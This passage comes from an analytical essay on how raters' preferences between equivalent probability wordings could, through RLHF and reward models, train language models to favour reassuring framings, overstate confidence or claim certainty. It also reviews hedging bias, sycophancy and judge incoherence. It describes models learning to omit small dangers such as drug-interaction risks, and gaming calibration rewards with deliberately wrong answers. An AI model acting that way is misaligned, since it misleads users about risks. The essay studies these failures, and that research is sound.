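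Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre describe a similar finding, that people more often called a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" when it had fallen from 50%, and "a small chance" when it had risen from 10%. Listeners seem to draw the matching inference from negative wording in general. The 2009 thesis *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* cites evidence that a negative expression of quantity leads readers to infer that something has fallen short of expectations.

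Listeners can also infer advice from a forecast. Collins and Mandel found that verbal forecasts conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability. In four later experiments with 1,771 participants, people interpreted a financial expert's low-probability forecasts more pessimistically when they were given in words than in equivalent numbers. People inferred recommendations that matched the direction of the wording, and these inferences helped explain their decisions. The difference did not appear for high-probability forecasts, where words and numbers point the same way.

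The inference is reasonable if speakers choose negative phrases to discourage people. It may also be reasonable for a rater to give the speaker a low mark because the advice turned out badly. But that mark measures the quality of the advice, which depends on both the probability and what the listener stood to gain or lose.

### Could leakage justify the congruency effect?

Neither Sher and McKenzie's experiments nor the studies of negative phrases asked people to grade a numerical forecast after the event. Still, their argument can be extended to Yeung's results. Suppose that a rater who hears a forecaster name a team infers that the forecaster rates that team more highly than most people do. The rater might then judge the forecaster by whether the forecast improved on the common view. Here is an invented example, with Brier scores (lower is better):

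| Forecast | Common view the rater infers | If A wins: forecast, common view | If B wins: forecast, common view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has a 70% chance | A has a 60% chance | 0.09, 0.16 | 0.49, 0.36 |
| B has a 30% chance | B has a 20% chance | 0.09, 0.04 | 0.49, 0.64 |

Each forecast, whether about A or B, beats the common view if the one it names wins. A rater who wanted to reward people for knowing better than the crowd would therefore always prefer the congruent statement, without making a logical error.

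Yeung's bus-pass experiment counts against this explanation. Participants read that the vote was "closely contested", so they already had some idea that most people put the chances near 50%. Someone who gave a 30% chance of failure therefore thought failure less likely than most people did, as did someone who gave a 70% chance of passing. Participants had little left to infer from the wording, yet when the proposition passed, the gap between the two statements was larger than in any other experiment. Sher and McKenzie report that, in hypothesis-testing tasks, the effect of wording nearly disappears once people know the background facts they would otherwise have to infer. "Closely contested" is vaguer than a stated probability, so a better test would tell raters exactly what most people had expected.

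Most participants in the last experiment agreed that the two wordings were logically the same but still rated them differently. Yeung accepts that a speaker's choice of wording may carry information, but argues that rating equivalent statements differently is a problem when the task is to evaluate a prediction.

Yeung's participants agreed that the statements were logically the same, but this supports the reply less than it may seem to. Sher and McKenzie would agree too, and they claim that the choice between the statements can still be informative. When participants said which wording sounded more natural, the most common answer was that they were about the same, but the rest leaned towards "an 80% chance that CTS would win" over "a 20% chance that NRT would win". A friend who picks the less natural wording therefore gives the listener some reason to wonder why.

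But Yeung is right that the question asked participants to rate the accuracy of the prediction. They knew both the stated probability and the result, so nothing they could infer about the friend's reasons would change how close the two were. The leakage argument works better for ratings of the forecaster's insight or trustworthiness, and participants may have inadvertently judged those instead.

### When training or chance determines the wording

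A choice of wording can give a listener information only if it is related to something the listener wants to know. If a coin toss decides between "70% for A" and "30% for B", P("A" | C) equals P("A" | not C), and the listener learns nothing from the choice. Yeung's experiments likewise assigned the wording at random. But participants read that a student or a friend had made the forecast, so they could still reasonably have inferred something about that person from the wording.

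A language model may name one outcome rather than another for several reasons. Models learn from human writing, so they may copy the habit of naming an outcome that has become likelier than people expected, and their wording would then be informative for the same reason as a person's. Often, though, the user's question determines which outcome the model names. Someone who asks "Could B win?" will probably get an answer about B, and a rater who can see the question has no reason to treat that choice as evidence of how likely B is. When the model samples between two phrasings that are about equally probable, the choice is close to random.

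Training on human ratings could also break the link between wording and expectations. If raters prefer one type of wording, training will encourage the model to use it even when the condition that once made it informative doesn't hold. People can adapt to speakers whose wording is unreliable, at least in a simple game. In *Friend or Foe?* (Leong and McKenzie, 2018), 73 pairs of students played 32 rounds in which a messenger chose between equivalent descriptions and a partner guessed the starting level from the one chosen. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the guess was right, and messengers chose informative descriptions that their partners used. For the last 16, the messenger scored only when the guess was wrong. Messengers then stopped choosing descriptions consistently, and their partners stopped drawing different conclusions from different descriptions.

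The players knew when their interests diverged, and they saw the result of every round. People who rate AI answers have neither advantage, so they may keep interpreting a model's wording as they would a colleague's long after training has made it uninformative. Sher and McKenzie themselves, in a short reference entry, *Framing Effects*, leave open how flexibly listeners use this kind of information.

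The leakage defence is therefore weaker for language models than for people. It can still excuse raters who don't know where a model's wording comes from, and it may sometimes be correct about models that have picked up human habits. But it can't make the ratings a good measure of calibration. A rater who prefers "30% for B" after B wins may take the wording as a sign that B was promising, but "70% for A" gives B the same chance.

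## What would a model learn from raters who judge this way?

None of the experiments described so far trained a language model. But we can write a rater's habits as a formula and calculate which statement would earn the highest average rating. Training pushes a model towards that statement. These results are derived mathematically, and they depend on assumptions that real training meets only roughly.

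Let q be the model's belief that the named outcome will happen and p the probability it states. Y is 1 if that outcome happens and 0 if it does not. The model chooses both the number and the outcome to name. Here is what it would learn from four kinds of rater if it believed that A had a 70% chance of winning:

| Rater | Rating | Best statement naming A | Best statement naming "not A" | Which would it name? |
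|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −(p − Y)² | 70% A | 30% not A | either |
| Congruency | −(p − Y)² + cY | 70% A | 30% not A | A |
| Level | −(p − Y)² + kp | 80% A | 40% not A | A |
| Straight-line | p(2Y − 1) | 100% A | 0% not A | A |

In the table, c can be any positive number and k is 0.2.

The Brier rater is the ideal. Reporting the honest probability, q, earns the highest average reward, −q(1 − q), and that reward is the same whichever outcome the model names.

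### A bonus for naming what happened

The congruency rater adds a bonus of c whenever the named outcome happens. Stating the honest number is still best, but naming A earns an extra 0.7c on average, while naming "not A" earns an extra 0.3c. In general, naming the likelier outcome has an advantage of c(2q − 1), so the model will always name it, however small the bonus.

This model would remain perfectly calibrated. Things it called 70% likely would happen 70% of the time, so a developer who checked only its calibration would find nothing wrong.

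Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the congruency rater's formula, with c = 1, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained models to answer questions and state their confidence, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. They prove that this reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct, along with its true confidence. An honest answer with confidence q earns q² on average, so "70% Canberra" earns 0.49 and "30% not Canberra" earns 0.09.

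When a question has many possible answers, the size of the bonus matters. Suppose c is 0.5 and the model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right. Giving that guess with 40% confidence earns −0.04 on average, while giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The proof by Damani and colleagues implies that c must be at least 1 to ensure that the absurd answer never earns more, however likely the best guess is to be right. They warn that models rewarded for calibration alone may learn to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. So a congruency bonus biases ratings when two statements are equivalent, but it rewards correctness when the model has to find the answer.

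### A bonus for high numbers

The level rater adds a bonus of kp, which grows with the stated probability p regardless of the outcome. Raising p adds k to the reward per unit, while the penalty for departing from the model's actual belief q grows at a rate of 2(p − q). The two rates are equal at p = q + k/2. With k = 0.2, the model adds ten percentage points to whatever it believes. If it believes A has a 70% chance of winning, it says "80% A" or, if the question is about A losing, "40% not A".

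Those two numbers add up to 120%, and in general complementary statements add up to 1 + k. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) calls forecasts that break the rules of probability in this way incoherent. They are also needlessly inaccurate. The Brier scores of "80% A" and "40% not A" total 0.20 if A wins and 1.00 if A loses. "70% A" and "30% not A" total 0.18 and 0.98, so the coherent pair does better either way.

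A developer could look for this bias by asking a model for the probability of each outcome and adding the two numbers. A total above 100% would not prove that raters caused the excess, though. Damani and colleagues found that their models' confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100% on types of question the models had not been trained on, even though the reward contained no bonus for high numbers.

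A model that learns to overstate its confidence by ten points can't go above 100%, so it states every belief of 90% or above as certainty. Anyone who knew the size of the bias could recover a belief below 90% by subtracting ten points from the stated figure, but they couldn't tell a belief of 91% from one of 99%.

### A penalty that grows too slowly

The straight-line rater awards p points if the named outcome happens and deducts p points if it doesn't. This may be close to what many people think is fair. According to Greenberg, one feature that makes a score feel intuitive is that more confident forecasts earn more points when they are right and lose more when they are wrong.

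The average rating is p(2q − 1). If q is above one half, this rises with p, so the model gets the highest average rating by stating 100%. When q is 0.7, an honest "70% A" gets 0.28 on average, while "100% A" gets 0.40.

When a model raises its stated chance that A wins from 70% to 80%, the straight-line rater adds 0.1 if A wins and subtracts 0.1 if A loses. Since A is more likely to win, the change raises the expected rating, and so does the next increase. Under the Brier score, the same change improves the score by only 0.05 if A wins and worsens it by 0.15 if A loses, so the expected score gets worse if A's chance really is 70%. The common proper scoring rules also reward confidence when the forecaster is right and penalize it when the forecaster is wrong, but the penalty grows faster than the reward.

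The problem also arises with more than two outcomes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and whose score is the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She would score 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 on average if she reported her beliefs honestly, but 0.70 if she said it would certainly be sunny.

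### What Yeung's ratings would reward

Actual raters may not fit any of these formulas, but one can calculate what a model would gain from the ratings Yeung collected. Averaging the ratings for actual and imagined results in the student vote gives:

| Statement | Rating if passed | Rating if failed | Average if passing has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% pass | 5.73 | 2.69 | 4.82 |
| 30% fail | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |

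The last column weights each result by its probability, so for "70% pass" it is 0.7 × 5.73 + 0.3 × 2.69. A model with well-founded 70% forecasts would gain almost a point on the seven-point scale by naming the more likely outcome. The difference was only 0.3 and not statistically significant when passing and failing were weighted equally.

The flat rating of "30% fail" is a separate problem, because a model can't learn from it whether 30% was the right number. Suppose a model says "30% fail" about a thousand proposals. Its average rating is 3.90 whether 300 of them fail, which makes the model calibrated, or 900 fail, which makes its forecasts terrible.

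The ratings of "70% pass" change with the results, but they don't measure calibration either. If all the proposals passed, the average rating would be 5.73, higher than the 4.82 for a calibrated set of forecasts. Raters may be right to prefer a forecaster who picks proposals that pass, but that preference doesn't necessarily reward stating the right probability. To test whether ratings reward calibration, an experimenter would have to compare ratings of different probabilities for the same event and see whether the best-rated probability rises with the true chance.

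It is also uncertain whether the ratings for "30% fail" are flat. About 60 people rated that statement, so the true difference between the two results could plausibly be half a point in either direction. A difference of that size might give the model some information, though much less than the three-point difference for "70% pass".

The four averages allow a rough estimate of c and k. Suppose a rating is a constant plus a multiple of the Brier rater's score, with a bonus for congruency (c) and another for a high number (k). Solving for the four unknowns gives c ≈ 0.4 and k ≈ 0.2, in units of the Brier score. A model trained on such ratings would name the more likely outcome and add ten points to its belief. But four unknowns can fit any four averages, so the fit is not evidence that the formula is right. The estimate of k also depends entirely on the difference that was not significant, so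 the true value could be zero.

If people's ratings fall with the square of the error, as in the Brier score, the model learns numbers that are honest or nearly so, but if ratings fall linearly, it learns to claim certainty. The student vote doesn't show which rule people follow. The possible errors were 0.3 and 0.7, which differ by 0.4, and their squares, 0.09 and 0.49, also differ by 0.4. This happens with every complementary pair, because p² − (1 − p)² equals p − (1 − p). An experiment would need at least one more pair, such as 90% and 10%, to tell the two rules apart. The nine percentages in Yeung's later poster might answer the question if the underlying ratings were available.

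### How training enlarges a preference

In Yeung's experiment with two investment analysts, 56 of 85 people chose the congruent analyst. For training on choices instead of ratings, that split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(56/29), or 0.66, under the Bradley-Terry formula.

A model makes its forecast before the outcome is known. If it assigns A a 70% chance, then by that estimate naming A will put it 0.66 ahead with probability 0.7 and 0.66 behind with probability 0.3. The average advantage is 0.4 × 0.66, or about 0.26.

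Hahami and colleagues give the well-known result of training on such a reward with a drift penalty. The probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the total is 1. Here r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. For two wordings, this means:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of naming the more likely outcome rise by a factor of e^2.6, or about 14. A model that used to choose the two wordings equally often would name the more likely outcome 93% of the time.

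The effect grows as the model becomes surer of the outcome:

| Belief in the likelier outcome | Average reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Share naming it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 | 4 | 79% |
| 70% | 0.26 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 190 | 99.5% |
| 99% | 0.64 | 630 | 99.8% |

A weight of 0.1 is within the typical range. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put that range at 0.01 to 0.1, and smaller weights amplify raters' preferences more. They calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, a weight of 0.1 leads the model to give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a weak preference between two synonyms could make one of them nearly disappear, and the same could happen with complementary statements, which are much like synonyms.

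Slocum and colleagues point out that this can be useful when raters disagree at random, because following the majority filters out the noise. It doesn't help when the majority shares a bias. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a drift penalty, the optimal model always gives the answer with the highest reward. A reward gap of any size would then be enough to determine its answer. Some developers, including Damani and colleagues, train without this penalty.

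A model can show the same bias without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the two wordings are equally common and the answers are otherwise equal, the preferred wording wins 94% of the time with four samples.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that how much RLHF changes a behaviour depends partly on how much the starting model's responses vary. If the model already names the likelier outcome 95% of the time, multiplying the odds by 14 raises the rate only to 99.6%. Models may have already learned this habit from human writing, in which case biased ratings would add little to it.

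Shapira and colleagues developed their theory for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, and tested part of it. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This supports the idea that a reward gap predicts which way behaviour will move, although they tested it on a different bias.

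### What the calculation assumes

The multiplier of 14 is an illustration, and the data behind it are fragile. When the congruent analyst came first, people chose that analyst by 35 to 9, which would give a multiplier of about 230. When the other analyst came first, the split was 21 to 20, which would give a multiplier of 1.2. The forecasts were also not quite equivalent, and each analyst had made two flat predictions.

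The calculation also assumes that the preference is equally strong whichever outcome occurs. In the analyst experiment, the less likely outcome happened. For the student vote, the congruent statement was rated 1.8 points higher when the likelier outcome happened and 1.2 points higher when it did not. If choices follow the same pattern, the true multiplier would be larger.

Raters must also compare the two wordings. Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between the two kinds of answer can create a reward gap between them. If both answers in every pair name the same outcome, raters' choices give no direct evidence of which outcome they want named.

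The reward model is normally given the question and the answer but not what happened later. This makes little difference to the choice of outcome. If A wins 70% of the time, raters will choose the statement about A in 66% of the cases where A wins and 34% of the cases where it doesn't, or 56% overall. A reward model fitted to these pooled choices would multiply the odds by 13 instead of 14.

Suppose that raters apply the Brier score perfectly to calibrated answers. Their ratings will average −0.21 for statements of 70%, −0.09 for statements of 90% and 0 for statements of 100%. A reward model with no information about the subject will learn only that extreme numbers get better ratings. A language model trained on it will learn to claim certainty, although no rater preferred that.

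A reward model that has information about the subject would give the best score to the number closest to its own estimate. The language model would then learn to state the reward model's estimate instead of its own. The results for the four raters hold only if each rating reflects what happened and feeds directly into training. Collecting new ratings as the model changes would help, because raters would see the confident forecasts fail.

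Getting raters to judge outcomes is possible but laborious. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did it by simulation, with a language model playing a customer and working out the consequences of a chatbot's advice. When the simulated customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction but made the advice worse, and the chatbot learned to exaggerate good features and play down bad ones. Having them rate the advice after seeing the consequences largely corrected this. But this method can introduce another bias, because a rater who knows the consequences can also judge a forecast by the outcome it named.

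Finally, the formulas assume that the model has a definite belief, that training finds the best strategy, and that nothing else about the answer changes. Real answers also differ in length, tone and content, and raters may care far more about those than about the uncertainty statement. A small reward gap would still matter on average, but it might take many comparisons for the reward model to learn it.

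### When a small risk matters most

Naming the more likely outcome is often harmless. If there are only two outcomes and the model reports its actual confidence, "70% A" gives a football fan the same information as "30% not A". A model that always followed this convention might be easier to understand.

The case is different when the less likely outcome should determine what someone does. Suppose a user asks about taking two medicines together, and the model believes there is a 10% chance of a dangerous interaction. The congruency rater would teach it to say that the combination is "90% likely safe". If the interaction would be 100 times as bad for the user as the trouble of calling a pharmacist, the call is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1%. The risk here is ten times that, but the answer sounds reassuring.

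The user could work out the 10%, but people react differently to the two wordings. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* cites findings that a 1% chance of dying in surgery worries people more than a 99% chance of surviving it. The evidence on side effects is weaker. In *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions*, one study found that negative wording raised expectations of side effects, another found this for three of four outcomes, and a third found no effect.

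More worry is not always better, either. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* reports that people overestimated the risk of side effects after both positive and negative wordings, but by less after the positive one. If that holds generally, "90% likely safe" might leave some people better informed about the size of the risk. But it wouldn't tell them what the danger is or what to watch for, as "a 10% chance of severe bleeding" would.

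The loss is much greater if training also changes the number:

| Model's belief in the danger | Congruency rater | Level rater (k = 0.2) | Straight-line rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% safe | 100% safe | 100% safe |
| 10% | 90% safe | 100% safe | 100% safe |
| 30% | 70% safe | 80% safe | 100% safe |

A careful user can still recover the risk from a model trained on the congruency rater's judgments. A model trained on the level rater's judgments leaves out every danger of 10% or less, and one trained on the straight-line rater's leaves out every danger below 50%. The level rater's error can reverse if the user asks for the chance of a dangerous interaction and the model has to name the danger. The model then reports a 1% risk as 11%.

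The pressure against naming a danger is also strongest when the danger is least likely. In the amplification example, the odds of naming safety rise 14-fold when the risk is 30%, 190-fold when it is 10% and 630-fold when it is 1%. A danger with a 1% risk doesn't happen 99 times in 100, so raters who judge by the named outcome will nearly always see a warning about it as a false alarm.

Raters might counter this by deducting an extra D points when a model said "safe" and someone was then harmed. For a 10% risk, naming the danger is the better choice only if 0.1D is greater than 0.8c, where c is the congruency bonus, so D must be more than 8 times c. For a 1% risk, D must be more than 98 times c. The penalty also appears in the data only when harm occurs, and a hundred ratings of independent 1% risks have a 37% chance of including no case of harm.

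Human forecasters can face a similar conflict. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* takes one set of probabilities and calculates the best warning policy for a forecaster who loses heavily from false alarms and for a member of the public who minds them less. At the three highest forecast levels, the member of the public would want a red warning, but the forecaster does best to issue an amber one and never issues a red one.

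## What has been found in feedback on language models?

No published study appears to have asked people to rate complementary probability statements from a language model, such as "there's a 70% chance it's Canberra" and "there's a 30% chance it isn't". Nor does anyone appear to have run this test on reward models or on AI judges, which are language models that rate other models' answers in place of people. A study may have been missed, because the question falls between psychology and machine learning. The congruency effect in feedback on AI is therefore still a prediction based on experiments on human forecasters.

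Some studies measure how people and reward models score answers that express doubt, but they vary how confident the model sounds, not which outcome it names. Other studies vary whether a question names an outcome or its opposite and measure how models respond. In most of them, nobody rates the answers.

### Hedged answers in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public datasets of chosen and rejected texts for phrases that express doubt or certainty. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with phrases like "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt, not towards certainty.

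The differences are small, and the datasets can't show that hedging caused them, since models may hedge more when their answers are worse. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which tested recent models, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. If the older datasets followed a similar pattern, raters who picked the better answer would have rejected hedged texts more often even if they didn't mind the hedging.

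Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies in 30 common phrasings such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain replies, 0.82 for replies that expressed certainty, and −1.86 for replies that expressed doubt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful replies corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one.

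The human preference was far weaker. If "9% less often" means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, the preference corresponds to a gap of 0.18. The comparison is rough because the test replies contained little except the phrase itself, while the datasets contain longer texts that differ in many ways. But it suggests that a reward model can penalize hedging much more heavily than its raters did. Even the smaller gap would matter in training, since with a drift penalty of 0.1 it would multiply the odds of a plain answer by about 6.

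After RLHF, models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 families shifted, as expected, from expressing doubt more often than certainty to expressing certainty more often.

### Reward models that see the same answer twice

A fairer test keeps the answer fixed and changes only the hedge. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *One Bias After Another*, using the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested and four others that were close to the best available. They used questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and presented each answer either without a hedge or after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

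Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a plain wrong answer. All five models instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The bias that Zhou and colleagues found in one early reward model therefore persists in much better ones.

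The researchers also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would score "high" highest mainly on questions where it could pick out the correct answer by itself. The correlation between scoring "high" highest and picking out the correct answer was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the oldest.

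As with the sports advisers' "I am not sure", the penalty could be for low confidence or for negative wording. The scores for wrong answers help to separate these explanations. In the experiments on verbal phrases, people tended to prefer negative wording when the event did not happen. A reward model with the same pattern would prefer "I'm not entirely sure" when the answer was wrong, but these models did the opposite. However, some of them may have been unable to detect that the answer was wrong, and a general penalty for negative wording would produce the same scores.

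Zhou and colleagues' 30 phrasings could also help test for an effect of direction. "Perhaps it's" and "I'm not certain it's" both express doubt, but only the second is negatively worded. If reward models scored the second lower at the same perceived probability, that would be evidence of such an effect. Complementary percentages would be just as easy to test, since the reward models are public and a researcher would only have to score "It's Canberra, and there's a 70% chance that's right" against "It's Canberra, but there's a 30% chance that's wrong" across a few thousand questions.

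Reward models do respond to other changes that leave the answer the same. Fein and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems at nearly three times the length. The oldest reward model was much better at picking the correct solution when it was long. Several newer ones were worse when it was long, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier preference for length. It is therefore plausible that reward models prefer one of two complementary statements, but these results don't suggest which one.

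Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty for hedging by removing a single component from each reward model's internal activations, with no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. The models therefore seem to represent hedging fairly simply. It is unknown whether they represent the named outcome as simply.

### What users do with a hedge, and how often they see one

People use a model's hedges to decide whether to trust it. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, along with the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI. The participants could rely on the AI or say they would look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty, and about as often when it was a plain statement. When the reply expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A plain statement therefore sounds as sure as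 "I'm certain", so a model that learns to drop its hedges will sound certain.

In another version of the game, participants learned after each question whether they had been right to rely on Marvin. When Marvin expressed certainty only about correct answers and doubt only about wrong ones, they soon followed these cues almost perfectly. Participants who saw Marvin sometimes be confidently wrong in the early rounds still made more mistakes after the confident errors stopped. People who rate AI answers seldom get this kind of feedback, so they probably react to hedges much like participants who never learned the answers.

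*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) cites two studies of reactions to how sure an answer sounds. One, an experiment by Kim and colleagues, examined how phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect users' reliance and trust. The other tested whether AI judges are robust to expressions of uncertainty.

Hedges remain fairly rare unless users ask for them. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions without asking the models how sure they were, and only about 5% of the answers expressed any doubt or certainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, more recent models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The two studies used different questions, so the figures don't measure a trend. The hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* were also a weak sign of error. If someone saw one right and one wrong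 answer, guessed that the more hedged one was wrong, and tossed a coin when they were equally hedged, the guess would be correct about 56% of the time.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites two related findings. When researchers asked models to rate their confidence in their own explanations, the ratings averaged 94% regardless of the explanations' quality. Models were also less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a user may most need to hear about a small risk.

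None of these figures records which outcome the models named. They leave open whether models already favour "70% A" over "30% not A".

### The same odds in the user's question

The study that comes closest to testing complementary statements changes the wording of the question instead of the answer. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on a medical, financial, legal or career decision. For example, one user is thinking of putting \$8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. In one version the user mentions a 60% chance of a good financial outcome, and in another a 40% chance that there won't be one. The researchers gave both versions, at four levels of probability, to seven language models, which had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

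The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. Models almost never switched between "yes" and "no" (0.6%). The most common change was from "uncertain" when the user mentioned success to "no" when the user mentioned failure. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, changed its recommendation in 63% of cases, while the others did so in 22% to 33%. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers to the two wordings disagreed 34% of the time, compared with 7% for repeated answers to the same wording, so chance variation can't explain the result.

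This is an effect of direction, but the size of the number also changes with the wording. The models rated the risk of the proposed action and their confidence in their recommendation from 1 to 5. The last two columns show how much higher those ratings were when the user mentioned failure:

| Chance of success | Number in the failure wording | Difference in risk | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
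| 20% | 80% | +0.54 | +0.79 |
| 40% | 60% | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| 80% | 20% | +0.11 | −0.14 |

The differences shrink as the stated chance of failure falls, whereas they should have stayed about the same if the models had responded only to which outcome the user named. At the two extremes, the models were more confident with whichever wording contained the larger number. This resembles the level effect, in which a high number makes the matter sound more settled. But models may also report more confidence whenever they commit to an answer, and at a 20% chance of success the failure wording could have helped them commit to "no".

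Zhang and colleagues then had three annotators with computer-science backgrounds rate 140 pairs of the answers. Each pair contained one model's answers to the two wordings of a question, and the annotators did not know which wording had produced which answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the answers to the failure wording higher for presenting the action as risky (3.51, against 3.24) and for guiding the user directly (3.55, against 3.23). Their ratings of how certain the answers sounded did not differ significantly (3.44, against 3.36). The annotators agreed with one another only moderately about risk, and less about directness and certainty.

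This experiment does not test the congruency effect, although it involves human ratings, AI answers and complementary probabilities. The annotators rated advice that models had given after reading different wordings. They did not compare two ways of stating the same forecast, or say which answer was more accurate or which they preferred. The result suggests that direction could still affect feedback indirectly. If raters like direct advice, a model will get better ratings when users ask about failure, even though no rater sees both wordings.

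Most of the difference disappeared when the question gave both probabilities, as in "60% that it will, 40% that it won't". Recommendations then changed in 6.7% of cases, about as often as when the models answered the same question twice. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves helped less, and recommendations still changed in 22.8% of cases.

### When a model is the judge

An AI judge may be sensitive to wording even if its verdicts look stable. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, answers set questions with probabilities instead of text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it a classic problem in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same average result. In the original human experiment, 72% chose the sure outcome when the problem described gains, and 22% when it described losses. Jev chose it in all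 500 trials with gains and in 485 of 500 with losses.

The probabilities behind these choices moved much more. Describing losses raised the probability that Jev gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. In a rewritten version of the problem, describing losses lowered it by 11 points, although Jev chose the certain outcome every time. An audit of the choices alone would have found almost nothing. A developer who used such probabilities as rewards would pass the shifts on to the model in training. The shifts would be hard to correct for because they went in opposite directions in the two versions.

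The experiment concerns risky choices, not the accuracy of forecasts. A simpler check on a judge is whether the probabilities it gives to a claim and its negation add up to 100%. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) explains that they need not, because the model answers each question in a separate call.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this check on Jev and on Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In some, the model had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked both whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not.

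Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation had a total that differed from 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times what its random variation would produce. Qwen's result depended on how the researchers obtained the probability. When they used the model's chance of beginning its reply with "yes", the total was off by 29.3 points and was usually too low. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen answered "no" to both the statement and its negation. When the researchers asked it to write down a probability, the total was off by 12.2 points and was slightly too high on average.

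This could bias a judge. For the label "implies", Qwen's first-word method gave an average of 11% to the statement that the label applied and 42% to the statement that it did not. Suppose a judge with these two estimates penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from the matching estimate. "A 70% chance that it applies" would get a penalty of (0.70 − 0.11)² = 0.35, while "a 30% chance that it doesn't" would get (0.30 − 0.42)² = 0.01. The two forecasts mean the same thing, but the one with the low number gets a much smaller penalty. If the judge's two estimates added up to more than 100%, forecasts with high numbers would tend to get the smaller penalty. The same model could therefore have either bias, depending on how developers extract its probabilities.

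### Success and failure

Models also give inconsistent probabilities when they act as forecasters. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models from eight companies about 60 everyday situations, such as whether someone would pass an exam. Each model estimated the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. These are some of the results, alongside those of Li and colleagues:

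| Model | Source | Average sum of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Cho and Koshiyama | 116.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Cho and Koshiyama | 113.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Cho and Koshiyama | 110.0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Cho and Koshiyama | 104.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cho and Koshiyama | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cho and Koshiyama | 92.3% |
| Jev | Li and colleagues | 105.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | Li and colleagues | 105.4% |
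| Qwen3.8-27B, first word | Li and colleagues | 73.6% |

Of the 16 models Cho and Koshiyama tested, 14 gave totals above 100%, and the two exceptions were both from Anthropic. Newer models have since replaced most of the 16. The results also seem to depend on the task, since Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's answers to complementary questions added up to almost exactly 100%.

Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimism, but their measure can't show that. They define it as

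skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

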